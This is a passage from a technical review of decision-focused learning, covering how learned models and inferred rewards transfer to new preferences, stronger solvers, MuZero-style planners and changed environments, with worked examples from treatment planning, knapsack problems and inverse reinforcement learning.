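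The decision-focused model's results at individual weights show how abruptly it failed. The reductions here are apparently percentages.

| Weight on tumour reduction | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.75 (training) | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in diameter | 18.6 | 19.8 | 14.6 | 38.6 | 50.1 | 54.5 |

Tumour reduction falls from 19.8 to 14.6 as the weight on it rises from 0.60 to 0.68. Discounting aside, more weight should never produce less reduction if the model is accurate and the planner exact. The planner is approximate because it is designed for continuous doses, so the model may not be the only cause.

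The paper also reports the coefficients of all three linear models. The simulator divides the tumour into growing, dormant and damaged dormant tissue, and the reward depends only on the total. The third and last rows of the table below are calculated from the reported figures.

| Quantity | Likelihood | Decision-focused | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the drug left after a month | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
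| Drug level added by a dose | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Total exposure from one dose | 3.2 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Constant monthly change, dormant tissue | 3.02 | 3.00 | 2.51 |
| Constant monthly change, damaged tissue | −2.66 | −2.66 | −2.17 |
| Constant monthly change, all three tissues | 1.31 | 1.37 | 1.37 |

The share of the drug left after a month has the same role as k in the invented case. With the other variables fixed, the decision-focused model estimates about half as much total exposure from a dose as the likelihood-trained model. The reward penalizes exposure, so this error matters more as the weight on side effects increases. The error can't fully explain the poor results, because underestimating exposure should by itself lead to more doses. In the decision-focused model, the drug level also depends on the calendar month and on damaged tissue, which both have a coefficient of zero in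 the likelihood-trained model.

The robust model's constants for dormant and damaged tissue each differ from the likelihood-trained model's by about half a unit, and the two differences almost cancel in the total. Since the reward counts only the total, averaging over w does little to correct the split between dormant and damaged tissue. The robust model, too, could therefore mislead a doctor who read the predicted amount of damaged tissue as a forecast, or a planner whose new reward counted damaged tissue separately.

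### HIV treatment and low blood pressure

In an HIV simulator, the reward had four parts: the viral load, the immune response and a penalty for each of two drugs. The model was a neural network with 32 hidden units. Training weighted the four parts equally, and the tests used weights between 0.1 and 0.7. Again the robust model had the highest returns over the range. When the penalty on one drug rose, the robust model's policy gave fewer doses of that drug and still lowered the viral load about as much as the decision-focused model's policy.

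Sharma and colleagues also fitted all three kinds of model to intensive-care records of patients with acute low blood pressure, from the MIMIC-IV database. They used four measurements to assign each patient to one of 24 possible states, splitting blood pressure at 70 mmHg, the oxygen ratio at 200 and the coma score at 12, and dividing creatinine into three levels. Records like these are a weaker test of transfer than a simulator because they show only what happened under the treatments doctors chose, so any estimate of how a new policy would have done is indirect.

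### Requirements of the method

Robust training requires a simulator of the true dynamics that the developer can run without limit. A hospital that could also run the simulator while planning treatments would have little need for a learned model, but the paper argues that faithful simulators can be slow, expensive or controlled by someone else. Its example is an "organ on a chip", a laboratory device that reproduces lung cancer in living tissue. The hospital would use such a simulator once, then plan with a small model that doctors can inspect. Planning took less than a second with the linear cancer model and about an hour with a neural-network planner.

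When only records exist, *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* estimates the transition model by using experts' near-optimal decisions to narrow down the possible dynamics. Benac, Sharma and colleagues test the method on intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. But an expert's choices are near-optimal only for particular goals, so a developer who applied the method to a ward with other goals would have to know what those experts were trying to achieve.

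The developer must also state the range of preferences in advance. Sharma and colleagues weight the whole range equally, and argue that doctors can usually name reasonable limits even if they can't say how common each preference is. Within those limits, the comparison somewhat favours the robust model, because it was the only one of the three trained on the range tested. The method gives no guarantee for preferences outside the limits, or for changes to anything but the weights on the existing parts of the reward. If the palliative team wanted to count days spent in hospital, which no part of the training reward had measured, robust training would give no reason to trust the model.

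### Whether a richer model would remove the problem

All the likelihood-trained models in these experiments were deliberately simple, so the results don't show that robust training beats a large, accurate model.

Even a large model is never exactly right, however, and *DT²* proves that any remaining error can matter. Suppose a treatment leads to remission in 60% of cases, but the best available model predicts 50%. We can always define a reward under which an alternative has a guaranteed value equal to that of a 55% chance of remission. The planner then wrongly chooses the alternative. This loses 5 points, and the loss can never exceed the model's 10-point error, so a more accurate model reduces the harm but doesn't rule it out.

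The paper's experiments suggest that flexible models still leave large errors. Its method estimates the return of each candidate policy from recorded data, then trains the model partly to rank the policies in that order. In six simulated control tasks, with five kinds of neural network, the method cut average regret from 4.08 to 1.88 compared with training for accuracy alone, while squared error rose by 17%. On a cancer simulator with chemotherapy and radiotherapy, regret over five treatment plans fell from 59.6 to 27.0, while squared error rose by only about 2%. A small change in overall accuracy can therefore accompany a large change in the choice of treatment.

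The researchers also tested the models on 11 treatment plans not used in training. Regret was 49.3 for the model trained on rankings and 95.9 for the one trained for accuracy, with standard errors of about 18 for both. Their rank correlations with the true order were 0.50 and 0.40, respectively. The reward stayed the same, so this is evidence about reuse on new treatment plans, but not under new goals.

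A toy system in the same paper suggests that even reuse on new policies has limits when the model is simple. An action a changes the state by a − a³, but the model must be a straight line. Training for accuracy on actions from −1.5 to 1.5 gives a line that slopes down. *DT²* training gives a line that slopes up, which matches the direction of the true effect across the candidate actions of −0.58, 0 and 0.58. If somebody later considered an action of 1.2, the state would fall by about 0.53. The *DT²* line would predict an increase, and only the line trained for accuracy would have the direction right.

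In *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs*, Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues (2026) tie the model to the true dynamics in a different way. (They are not the Zhao, Kim and colleagues who introduced decision calibration.) They describe a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Their loss penalizes predicted visit frequencies that would be impossible under the true transition probabilities, and they prove that the true parameters minimize it. The proof does not automatically extend to the smoothed version of the loss that they use to stabilize training.

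In the monthly-dose example, this loss would rule out k = 0 even at w = 1, because k = 0 predicts the wrong toxicity levels for a patient who gets a dose every month. But the true parameters needn't be the only minimizer, since any model whose plan and predicted visits match those of a truly best policy also reaches the minimum. If toxicity clears at a different rate in months without a dose, the loss doesn't determine a separate parameter for that rate as long as skipping a dose never looks better, yet a palliative team that wants to stop the drug would be relying on that parameter.

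## The same predictions given to a different or stronger solver

A solver that finds better solutions can produce worse decisions when the predictions are wrong. Suppose a courier can choose from three items to carry in a bag with a capacity of 10.

| Item | Weight | True value | Predicted value | Predicted value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 5 | 1.00 |
| B | 4 | 8.4 | 4.2 | 1.05 |
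| X | 6 | 8 | 5.7 | 0.95 |

A greedy solver takes items in order of predicted value per unit of weight and skips any that no longer fit. It takes B and then A, which leaves no room for X. A and B have a true total value of 18.4, the highest that fits in the bag. An exact solver picks the combination with the highest predicted total, so it chooses B and X, predicted at 9.9, over A and B, predicted at 9.2. The true value of B and X is only 16.4, so switching to the exact solver raises regret from 0 to 2.

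The greedy solver's choice depends only on the order of the items by value per weight, so training on its regret can't correct predictions that already have this order right. These predictions do, but they make X look almost as good as A per unit of weight, when it is really worth a third less. The greedy solver chooses correctly as long as X's predicted value is less than 1.2 times A's, but the exact solver chooses correctly only if it is less than A's. Predictions between these two limits fail only with the exact solver. If the predictions were accurate, the exact solver could never do worse than the greedy one.

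### Training through a relaxation

Developers make this kind of switch when they train with a fast solver and deploy an exact one. Training may call the solver for every example on every pass through the data. For packing, matching and routing, exact solutions take a lot of computation and even approximate ones remain demanding, as *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) notes. Wan and Liu list several substitutes for the exact solver, including relaxations, smaller feasible regions and neural networks that approximate it.

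A linear relaxation lets the solver take fractions of items. For the courier, the solver then takes B, A and a sixth of X with either the true or the predicted values. Regret measured on the relaxation is therefore zero, so training on it would not correct the error.

The SPO+ loss detects this error but not a larger version of it. The loss is zero only if the best solution stays best when the solver uses twice the predictions minus the true values. For the predictions in the table, this gives 0, 0 and 3.4, so the relaxation takes X first and training corrects the error. For predictions of 20, 16.8 and 21, it gives 30, 25.2 and 34. The relaxation again takes B, A and a sixth of X, so the loss is zero, but an exact solver given these predictions still takes B and X.

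*Score Function Gradient Estimation to Widen the Applicability of Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) constructs a similar case, in which some predictions have zero regret on the relaxation but lead to the wrong whole-number solution. The more such predictions a problem has, the less useful its relaxation is for training.

Experiments suggest the problem is often small. Mandi, Demirović and colleagues (2019), in *Smart Predict-and-Optimize for Hard Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, studied knapsacks and the scheduling of machines around energy prices. For training, they considered several solvers that need less computation, including a relaxation, a greedy algorithm and an exact solver that stops once it is close enough to the best answer. They conclude that training through the relaxation is often sufficient even when the final decisions must be whole numbers. This approach also beat the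 method of Wilder and colleagues in most cases.

### Why a relaxation is often good enough

Structured prediction, an older branch of machine learning, offers an explanation. A model scores the parts of a possible answer, such as the links between words in a sentence, and a solver searches for the answer with the highest total score. The solver often works on a relaxation of the problem.

A relaxation allows fractional decisions as well as every feasible whole-number one. If its best solution has no fractions, no whole-number decision is better. Apart from ties, switching to an exact solver can therefore change the decision only when the relaxation returns fractions.

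Training through the relaxation tends to make fractional solutions rarer, because it penalizes any that score higher than the right answer. *Train and Test Tightness of LP Relaxations in Structured Prediction* (2015) cites two earlier experiments that compared how often solutions had no fractions after each kind of training.

| Task | Trained through the relaxation | Trained through an exact solver |
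|---|---|---|
| Parsing sentences | 92.88% | 83.47% |
| Assigning several labels to each example | 99.57% | 17.7% |

The second row also shows that the opposite switch is risky. If a developer trained the labelling model through an exact solver and then deployed the relaxation to save time, more than four-fifths of the answers would contain fractions.

This protection is weaker for knapsacks. The relaxation fills the knapsack completely, so it usually has to take a fraction of an item, as it did with X. *Train and Test Tightness* also constructs a case in which training with the relaxation still leaves fractional solutions.

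A greedy algorithm has no such protection, because it considers only some of the feasible decisions. According to *Reified Context Models* (2015), Finley and Joachims found in 2008 that the approximate solvers that worked best in training were those that, like relaxations, allow too many outputs. *Learning to Predict Combinatorial Structures* (2009) describes a 2007 result by Kulesza and Pereira that training can fail even when the approximate solver has a strong guarantee on the quality of its solutions. For example, if a solver is guaranteed to get within 10% of the best predicted total, we still can't tell from the guarantee which decisions it will miss.

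A predictor can also learn to compensate for its solver's mistakes. *Learning Convex Inference of Marginals* (2012) reports an example from Wainwright's 2006 work, which used the same approximation in both training and use. Errors in the learned parameters partly cancelled the approximation's errors, so the approximate method could do better with the learned parameters than with the true ones. A better solver would remove the approximation's errors but leave the errors in the parameters.

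### Caches and neural substitutes

During training, a developer can keep a cache of past solutions and use the predictions to compare only those, instead of solving every problem. Suppose the courier's cache contains "A and B" and "X alone". Their predicted totals are 9.2 and 5.7, so the predictions rank them correctly. An exact solver also considers "B and X", which isn't in the cache, and chooses it.

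Mandi, Bucarey and colleagues tested the effect of a small cache on their hardest problem, a scheduling task. Calling the solver for 10% of the training instances instead of all of them barely changed the regret of three of their four losses. The fourth, which matches each solution's predicted total to its true total, already did worse than the others. The cache therefore seems to have held enough of the relevant alternatives in this task.

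Zheng and colleagues replace the solver with a neural network. For problems such as planning a tour, the network first learns from known travel times to give each road a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly it is selected. The developer then freezes the network and trains the predictor through it. The predictor still outputs travel times, so a company can pass them to an ordinary solver or to the frozen network, followed by a simple step that builds a valid tour. Zheng and colleagues report that the neural version is faster and offers a better balance of quality and speed. This result doesn't show how much performance the predictor loses when an ordinary solver replaces the network it trained with.

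### Randomly perturbed solvers

Methods such as PFYL solve the problem many times with random noise added to the predicted costs, so their results depend on the size of the predictions, unlike those of an exact solver. Suppose training adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 minute to each prediction for the two roads that take 30 and 40 minutes.

| Prediction | Exact solver's choice | How often the perturbed solver takes the second road |
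|---|---|---|
| (0.003, 0.004) | first road | 50% |
| (3, 4) | first road | 24% |
| (30, 40) | first road | almost never |
| (300, 400) | first road | almost never |

Spitzer and Sanson (2026), in *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization*, explain how this affects training. If the predictions are too large relative to the noise, every perturbed run returns the same road and the gradient is zero. A predictor that outputs (400, 300) would then stay wrong, because no run returns the faster road. If the predictions are too small, the noise alone determines the choice, and the gradient contains no information about the prediction. The developer sets the noise level before training, but the predictions can grow or shrink during training, so a level that works at the start may not work later.

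The effect differs between methods:

- Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers (DPO), which averages over noisy solver runs, fails in both of the ways just described.
- DBB compares the decision for the predicted costs with the decision after adding a multiple of the true costs. If the predictions are too large, the two decisions are the same and the gradient is zero. If they are too small, training only imitates the best observed decision.
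- SPO+ adds no random noise, but the true costs that it subtracts act as a perturbation. If the predictions are too small, the solver picks the slowest route whatever the predictor outputs. If they are too large, training again becomes imitation.

Imitation ignores how much time each decision saves, which is why it favoured the river road on the drawbridge mornings.

Spitzer and Sanson's remedy is to rescale the predicted cost vector before perturbing it. One version divides the vector by its length ‖ĉ‖. A softer version uses

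ĉ / (1 + ‖ĉ‖/κ),

which leaves short vectors almost unchanged and keeps the length of any vector below κ. Neither version changes an exact solver's decision, so any improvement must come from better training. They tested both on three shortest-path datasets and three matching datasets, with ten runs each. The table shows regret on the third shortest-path dataset, where training on squared error had a regret of 19.79%.

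| Method | No rescaling | Length 1 | Soft limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 125.57% | 13.10% | 15.72% |
| DBB | 10.15% | 9.63% | 11.29% |
| SPO+ | 8.43% | 7.67% | 8.50% |

DPO's result shows how badly training can fail when the noise and the predictions have different scales. The other improvements were mostly small. Across the six datasets and three methods, the soft limit lowered regret in 14 of 18 comparisons and fixing the length lowered it in 12, so the paper's claim of consistent improvement is too strong.

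Rescaling also can't guarantee a useful gradient, because a long vector such as (1,000, 1,000.1) can still be close to a tie. The paper leaves the question of how to keep predictions away from ties to future research.

Removing the noise after training changes the solver. On the drawbridge mornings, the perturbed solver took the river road 80% of the time after PFYL training, for an average trip of 0.8 × 34 + 0.2 × 30 = 33.2 minutes. An exact solver given the same predictions takes the river road every day, so the driver's average loss relative to the motorway rises from 3.2 minutes to 4.

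### What researchers have measured

Nobody appears to have isolated the loss from giving a decision-focused predictor to a stronger solver. To do so, a researcher would have to train a predictor with a weaker solver, freeze it, test it with both that solver and a stronger one, and compare it with a predictor trained with the stronger solver. Mandi, Demirović and colleagues cover part of this by comparing weaker and exact solvers in training.

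In their energy-storage test, Xu and colleagues evaluated the same predictions with a linear relaxation and with a scheduler that allows only whole-number decisions. The average regrets were nearly equal, even though the relaxation can return fractional schedules for this problem. This suggests that the two solvers are nearly interchangeable here, but the test covers only one scheduling problem and two closely related solvers.

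The direct evidence for one-off decisions is therefore reassuring but limited, and most of the failures are in constructed examples. Researchers have studied the question more closely for sequential decisions.

### Models that get only the values right

MuZero is a game-playing program from DeepMind that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. It plans with a learned model of the game, but the model is not trained to predict the next board or screen. Like decision-focused learning, its training concentrates on what the planner needs.

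The theory behind such models starts from the value of a policy, v_π(s), which is the average discounted reward from state s onwards for an agent that follows policy π. One way to compute it is to start with any guess v and repeatedly apply the Bellman update,

T_π v(s) = average of [r(s, a) + γ v(s′)],

where a is the action that the policy takes, r is the reward and s′ is the next state. A model is value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if its updates match the true ones for every policy and function in those sets. If the sets include all policies and all functions, only a perfect model qualifies.

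*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) defines a looser condition. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies if it gives each of them the right value in every state. It can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect those values, such as the background of an image. The paper proves that if this holds for every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in a given state), the best policy in the model is also the best in reality.

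Leaving out even one policy can break this guarantee. In an invented game, the player moves left or right twice. The model has learned from a player who always goes left first.

| Moves | True total reward | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| left, left | 5 | 5 |
| left, right | 3 | 3 |
| right, left | 2 | 9 |
| right, right | 8 | 1 |

The model gives the correct value to every policy that starts with a left move. A planner that considers only those policies earns 5. A planner that searches all four policies picks right and then left, and earns 2. It too misses the best policy, which is worth 8, because the model gives that policy a value of 1.

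MuZero trains on segments of games it has played. It runs the model forward for several steps with the actions it took, then adjusts three predictions at each step. The predicted reward should match the reward received, and the predicted value should match the later rewards plus an estimate of what follows. The third, the policy prior, gives each action a probability that should match how often the search tried it. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, a simplified version of this training loss is an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. But the data come from the policies MuZero has followed, not from every deterministic policy.

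### Testing MuZero's model

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how far the model's accuracy extends. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) for 100,000 steps, 30 on Lunar Lander for 1 million steps, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout for 500,000 steps. They compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the real game gave.

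The error for MuZero's own policy was close to zero over short sequences but grew steadily up to the longest sequences used in training, which were 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced its data.

The researchers next tested the model on every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. This held in all three games throughout training, and seemed to become clearer later in training.

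They also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy at another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. These errors limit how much a planner can improve by searching further. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

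### Search with and without the policy prior

MuZero plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly simulates sequences of actions and spends more simulations on the promising ones. At each point, it picks the action with the highest

Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the estimated value of action a, p(a) is its probability under the policy prior, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total for all actions. The constant c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly. After 100 simulations, an untried action with a prior of 1% gets a bonus of about 0.13. If the prior instead gave each of four actions 25%, the bonus would be about 3.1, and the search would be much more likely to try the action.

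He et al. compared searches that used MuZero's prior with "free search", which gives every action equal prior probability. They ran each kind of search with the learned model and with the true rules of the game. To focus on the model, they replaced the network that normally estimates the value of positions at the end of a simulated sequence with random play inside the model.

Free search with the learned model worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but much less well than with the true rules, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy prior, search in the learned model improved on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than search with the true rules did. In Breakout, adding simulations helped, but the search never beat the prior.

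The prior normally saves time by directing the search to good actions. He et al. argue that it also keeps the search near actions for which the model is accurate. In Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps, sequences simulated with the prior had smaller errors than those simulated without it. In Lunar Lander and Cart Pole, removing the prior hurt performance more with the learned model than with the true rules. This was not true in Breakout, so model errors may explain less of the failure there.

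A planner that ignores the prior is therefore risky. It will try unfamiliar actions and run more simulations of any action whose value the model greatly overestimates. A larger search budget doesn't fix this, because the additional simulations use the same faulty model. A similar problem can arise when a developer optimizes more strongly against a learned reward model.

### World models under six planners

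A good model doesn't always fail when the planner changes. In *VISCORE*, Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026) tested 36 saved versions of world models with six planners each, keeping the goals and the planning objective the same. These models turn camera images into lists of numbers and predict how those numbers change after each action. Four of the planners sampled many possible action sequences, and two improved sequences by following the model's gradient. The planners used between 100 and 9,000 model evaluations per plan.

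To judge the models, they used a score made of three factors, multiplied together:

- Veracity measures whether the predicted outcome of a sequence of actions is accurate enough for the task.
- Influence measures whether different actions lead to distinguishable predicted outcomes.
- Sobriety measures how well the model resists misleading a search. The researchers take an expert's actions and set the goal to the outcome those actions really reached. A small search then looks for other actions that the model predicts will get even closer. The more often it finds them, the lower the score.

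For each planner and task, they ranked the models by this score and by success rate, then compared the two rankings. The tasks were pushing a T-shaped block, moving a jointed arm to a target and navigating between two rooms. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders match and −1 when they are reversed, was positive in all 18 combinations of planner and task, ranging from 0.29 to 0.91 with a median of 0.67. Models that scored better generally led to more success, whichever planner used them.

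Part of this agreement could come from the score itself, because the researchers recalculated sobriety with a search suited to each type of planner. But veracity, which they calculated only once per model, also correlated positively in all 18 combinations, with coefficients from 0.31 to 0.94.

The score was less reliable for comparing models across tasks. When all three tasks were pooled, the correlation was between 0.81 and 0.87 for four of the planners, but only 0.51 for predictive sampling, which samples sequences in a single round, and 0.12 for gradient search from a single starting point. These two planners were much weaker on some tasks than on others. For example, predictive sampling succeeded 41.3 percentage points less often than the standard planner at pushing the block, but only 4.3 and 3.3 points less often on the other two tasks.

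A fourth task, in which a robot moves a cube, was a clearer exception. In an earlier test with the standard planner, the score correlated slightly negatively with success. The robot succeeds only if its gripper closes on the cube, which none of the three factors measures.

These results only partly address the concern about MuZero. Wu and colleagues show that models trained to predict what happens next can still work with a different planner, but MuZero's model learns to predict only rewards, values and action probabilities. None of the alternative planners used more model evaluations than the standard one, so the study tests transfer to different and often weaker planners, but not to a much stronger search.

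## Rewards inferred from one planner's choices

In the cases so far, the developer knew the true costs or rewards, at least for past data. Sometimes nobody can write the reward down. A developer of a household robot, for example, may only be able to watch what people do at home. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the planner's task by looking for a reward function that would have produced the observed behaviour. Inverse optimization does the same for one-off decisions.

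The inference needs an assumption about how the person plans. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption a behavioural model and describe three common ones. The simplest is that the person always takes the best action. A Boltzmann-rational person takes better actions more often, with

P(a) proportional to e^(βQ(a)).

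Here Q(a) is the total discounted reward from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. The third model, maximum causal entropy, describes someone who seeks reward but also values acting randomly.

The learner fits the reward to one assumed planner. The reward can therefore mislead if the person plans differently, or if the developer gives it to a planner that looks further ahead.

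### A snack now or a meal in three steps

Suppose a hungry person is one step from a snack worth 2 and three steps from a meal worth 10. Walking is worth 0, and eating ends the trip. The person looks only one step ahead, so they compare 2 for the snack with 0 for a step toward the meal, and take the snack.

A learner that assumes perfect planning without discounting infers that the snack is worth at least as much as the meal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the meal could be worth up to about 2.5, still far below 10. A learner that knows the person's horizon infers only that the snack is worth more than 0. The person never compared the snack with the meal, so the meal could have any value. The table gives examples of rewards that fit each assumption and shows what a planner that looks three steps ahead does with them.

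| Assumption about the person | Inferred snack | Inferred meal | Planner's choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planning | 2 | 1 | snack | 8 |
| One-step horizon | 2 | 0 | snack | 8 |
| One-step horizon | 2 | −50 | snack | 8 |
| One-step horizon | 2 | 50 | meal | 0 |

The planner always takes the snack under the wrong assumption, except in ties, while under the right one its choice depends on the value the learner fills in for the meal. But a developer who knows that the meal's value is undetermined can at least collect more data.

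Not all additional data would help. Suppose the developer also watches the person at the restaurant door, where eating is worth 10 and going home is worth 0, and the person eats. Values of −10 for eating and −20 for going home fit this choice equally well, but a long-horizon planner that used them would stay away from the restaurant. Adding the same amount to every action in one place never changes the choice of someone who looks only one step ahead, but it changes the value a long-horizon planner assigns to going there. To compare the two foods, the developer has to watch the person somewhere that offers both and assume that each food is worth the same everywhere.

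Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove a general version of this. Their proof covers people who have a fixed horizon or discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt). The theorem applies to environments that always end after a limited number of steps and in which the person's actions affect the chance of reaching at least one non-final state. It also requires the person's weight on the next reward relative to the current one to differ from the planner's discount factor γ. Under these conditions, every true reward has an alternative that produces exactly the same behaviour in the person but has different optimal policies for the planner. The hungry person's relative weight is 0, so the theorem applies to any planner with γ above 0.

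The paper illustrates hyperbolic discounting with a gym membership. Joining is worth −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, with k = 1. Before joining, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person doesn't exercise. Someone who doesn't foresee this change of mind buys a membership and never uses it.

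If going home is worth 0, a learner that assumes ordinary discounting can explain this behaviour only by inferring that buying a membership has zero or positive reward. A planner given a small positive reward for buying would also buy memberships and never exercise. With the true reward, any planner with a discount factor above about 0.59 would buy a membership and exercise.

### Changes to a reward that behaviour does not reveal

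Even a learner with the right behavioural model can't recover the reward completely. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue the changes to a reward that different kinds of data fail to detect. Three are especially important:

- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
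- Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′.
- Redistribution over next states changes the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action but keeps their average the same.

Potential shaping is the counterpart of the junction potentials on a road network. Over n steps, from s₀ to sₙ, it changes the total discounted reward to

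old total + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of the states in between cancel, and without discounting (γ = 1) the change is Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), as for a route between two junctions. The theory sets Φ to zero at terminal states, which prevents the error that made one hospital look further away than another. If the process never ends, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero. In both cases, every policy's total from a given starting state changes by −Φ(s₀), so the policies' ranking stays the same.

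In the drawbridge example, redistributing reward between the bridge's two states can leave the driver's choice unchanged. If each minute counts as −1, the river road is worth −25 when the bridge is down and −70 on the one morning in five when it is up. The average is −34, so a driver who plans well takes the motorway, which is worth −30. A reward of −40 with the bridge down and −10 with it up also averages −34 and leads to the same choice, but it would mean that a raised bridge saves time.

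Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the other. How much a developer can learn within these limits depends on the data.

| Data, in unlimited amounts | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | any change that leaves the same actions best |
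| Choices of a Boltzmann-rational person with known β | potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of short pieces of behaviour | rewards for steps that can't occur |

Someone who never makes mistakes reveals the least, because the learner finds out which actions are best but not how the others compare. Similarly, forecast B didn't need to rank the slower roads correctly to achieve zero regret on a route. A Boltzmann-rational person makes mistakes less often as the gap in value grows, so the learner can rank every policy correctly in the environment where it observed the person. Using the wrong β only rescales the inferred reward.

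Noisy comparisons reveal even more if people compare single steps with doing nothing. With β = 1, a person who prefers a step to doing nothing 88% of the time must give it a reward of about 2. This assumes the noise follows the Boltzmann formula exactly.

### New surroundings or a new discount factor

The undetermined parts of the reward matter when the environment changes. Suppose the drawbridge is now up on half of all mornings. The river road's true average falls to −47.5, but the alternative reward gives −25, which is higher than the motorway's −30. A planner that uses the alternative reward therefore takes the river road and loses an average of 17.5 minutes a day.

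Skalse and colleagues prove that such an error has no upper limit. If an action's outcome probabilities have changed, then for any new average reward we choose, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives the action that average. This is possible because the old and new averages weight the outcome rewards differently, so fixing the old one doesn't determine the new one. The theorem covers all data that don't reveal redistribution, including anything the learner could calculate from the values Q. It doesn't cover the noisy comparisons in the table, which would also determine the new average unless the change makes new outcomes possible.

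Potential shaping causes a similar problem when the discount factor changes. Suppose a different hungry person plans well with γ = 0.9. At the corner, the meal is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 to them, so they walk past the snack. A learner could infer the correct rewards plus a potential of 200 at the first stop on the walk. This adds 0.9 × 200 = 180 to the step into that stop and subtracts 200 from the step out of it. At γ = 0.9 the two changes cancel, because 180 − 0.9 × 200 = 0. For a planner that uses the inferred rewards with γ = 0.95, they add up to 180 − 0.95 × 200 = −10. The meal is now worth about 9, so the walk is worth about −1 in total and the planner takes the snack.

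In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate presumed that small changes in the discount factor or the environment would lead to similar optimal policies. Their longer 2024 analysis shows that nothing guarantees this. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where a small distance means that planning with one reward can't lose much under the other. However small the change, and whatever behaviour the learner observes, some of the rewards that fit that behaviour are at the maximum distance from each other in the new setting. For a new discount factor, the proof requires data that don't reveal potential shaping and at least one state where the person's action affects what happens next. For new transition probabilities, it requires data that don't reveal redistribution, and a change in a single state is enough.

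The hungry person example shows why a small change in γ can be enough. If γ rises from 0.9 to 0.901, the planner loses only 0.2 with a potential of 200, but 10 with a potential of 10,000. The behaviour doesn't limit how large the potential can be. A learner that prefers small or simple rewards would be unlikely to choose 10,000, but Skalse and Abate leave the effect of such preferences largely to future work. The theorems rule out a general guarantee of transfer, but they can't be used to predict how often transfer fails. Relearning experiments can measure that directly.

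If two rewards have the same optimal policies from every state, they still have the same optimal policies when the person starts in a different state.

### When a reward transfers better than a policy

A common reply is that even an imperfect reward transfers better than a copy of the person's behaviour. If the snack bar closes, a robot that has only learned to turn left at the corner for a snack has no plan, but one with a reward can plan again. The theorems are consistent with this, because they compare the inferred reward with the true one, not with a copied policy. Skalse and Abate themselves cite inverse reinforcement learning as a way to make imitation more robust in unfamiliar situations.

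A stronger claim, that the inferred reward will lead to the right policy in the new environment, can hold if the reward depends only on the current state. This condition rules out redistribution, because the reward no longer depends on the outcome of an action. It allows potential shaping only where the shaping adds the same amount for every action available in a state.

On a grid where the person can stay put or move to any neighbouring square, this forces all the potentials to be equal, so they add the same constant to every square's reward. If the task never ends, that constant affects all policies equally, even if the walls or the discount factor change, so the reward inferred from a Boltzmann-rational person transfers.

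But making the reward depend only on the state isn't enough to identify it when people have few choices. Suppose "bridge down" and "bridge up" are separate states, each with its own reward, and the driver can only continue to the destination. The pairs (−25, −70) and (−40, −10) still have the same average and explain the same choices. If the reward can also depend on the action, Skalse and Abate show that choices can't rule out an added term equal to γ times the average potential of the next state, minus the potential of the current one, for any set of potentials. That average depends on the transition probabilities, so the added terms may no longer cancel when those probabilities change.

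Observing people in several environments can also reduce the ambiguity about their rewards. Skalse and Abate report that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed this in 2021 for people who follow the maximum-entropy model and whose rewards depend on the state and the action. In the drawbridge example, if the motorway is known to be worth −30, a Boltzmann-rational driver's choices reveal the river road's average reward, which is −34 when the bridge is up on a fifth of mornings and −47.5 when it is up on half. Only rewards of −25 with the bridge down and −70 with it up give both averages, and they also give the right average for any other frequency. Observing more mornings at the original frequency would not have identified these two rewards. Similarly, each extra routing task that shared the travel-time forecast helped only if it involved a new comparison.

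### Learning how the person plans

These remedies still depend on the behavioural model. Skalse and Abate show that assuming Boltzmann rationality leads to the right optimal policies for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. The short-sighted person at the corner doesn't meet this condition, because they usually take the snack when the meal is better. Assuming perfect planning doesn't allow for similar departures from the assumed behaviour.

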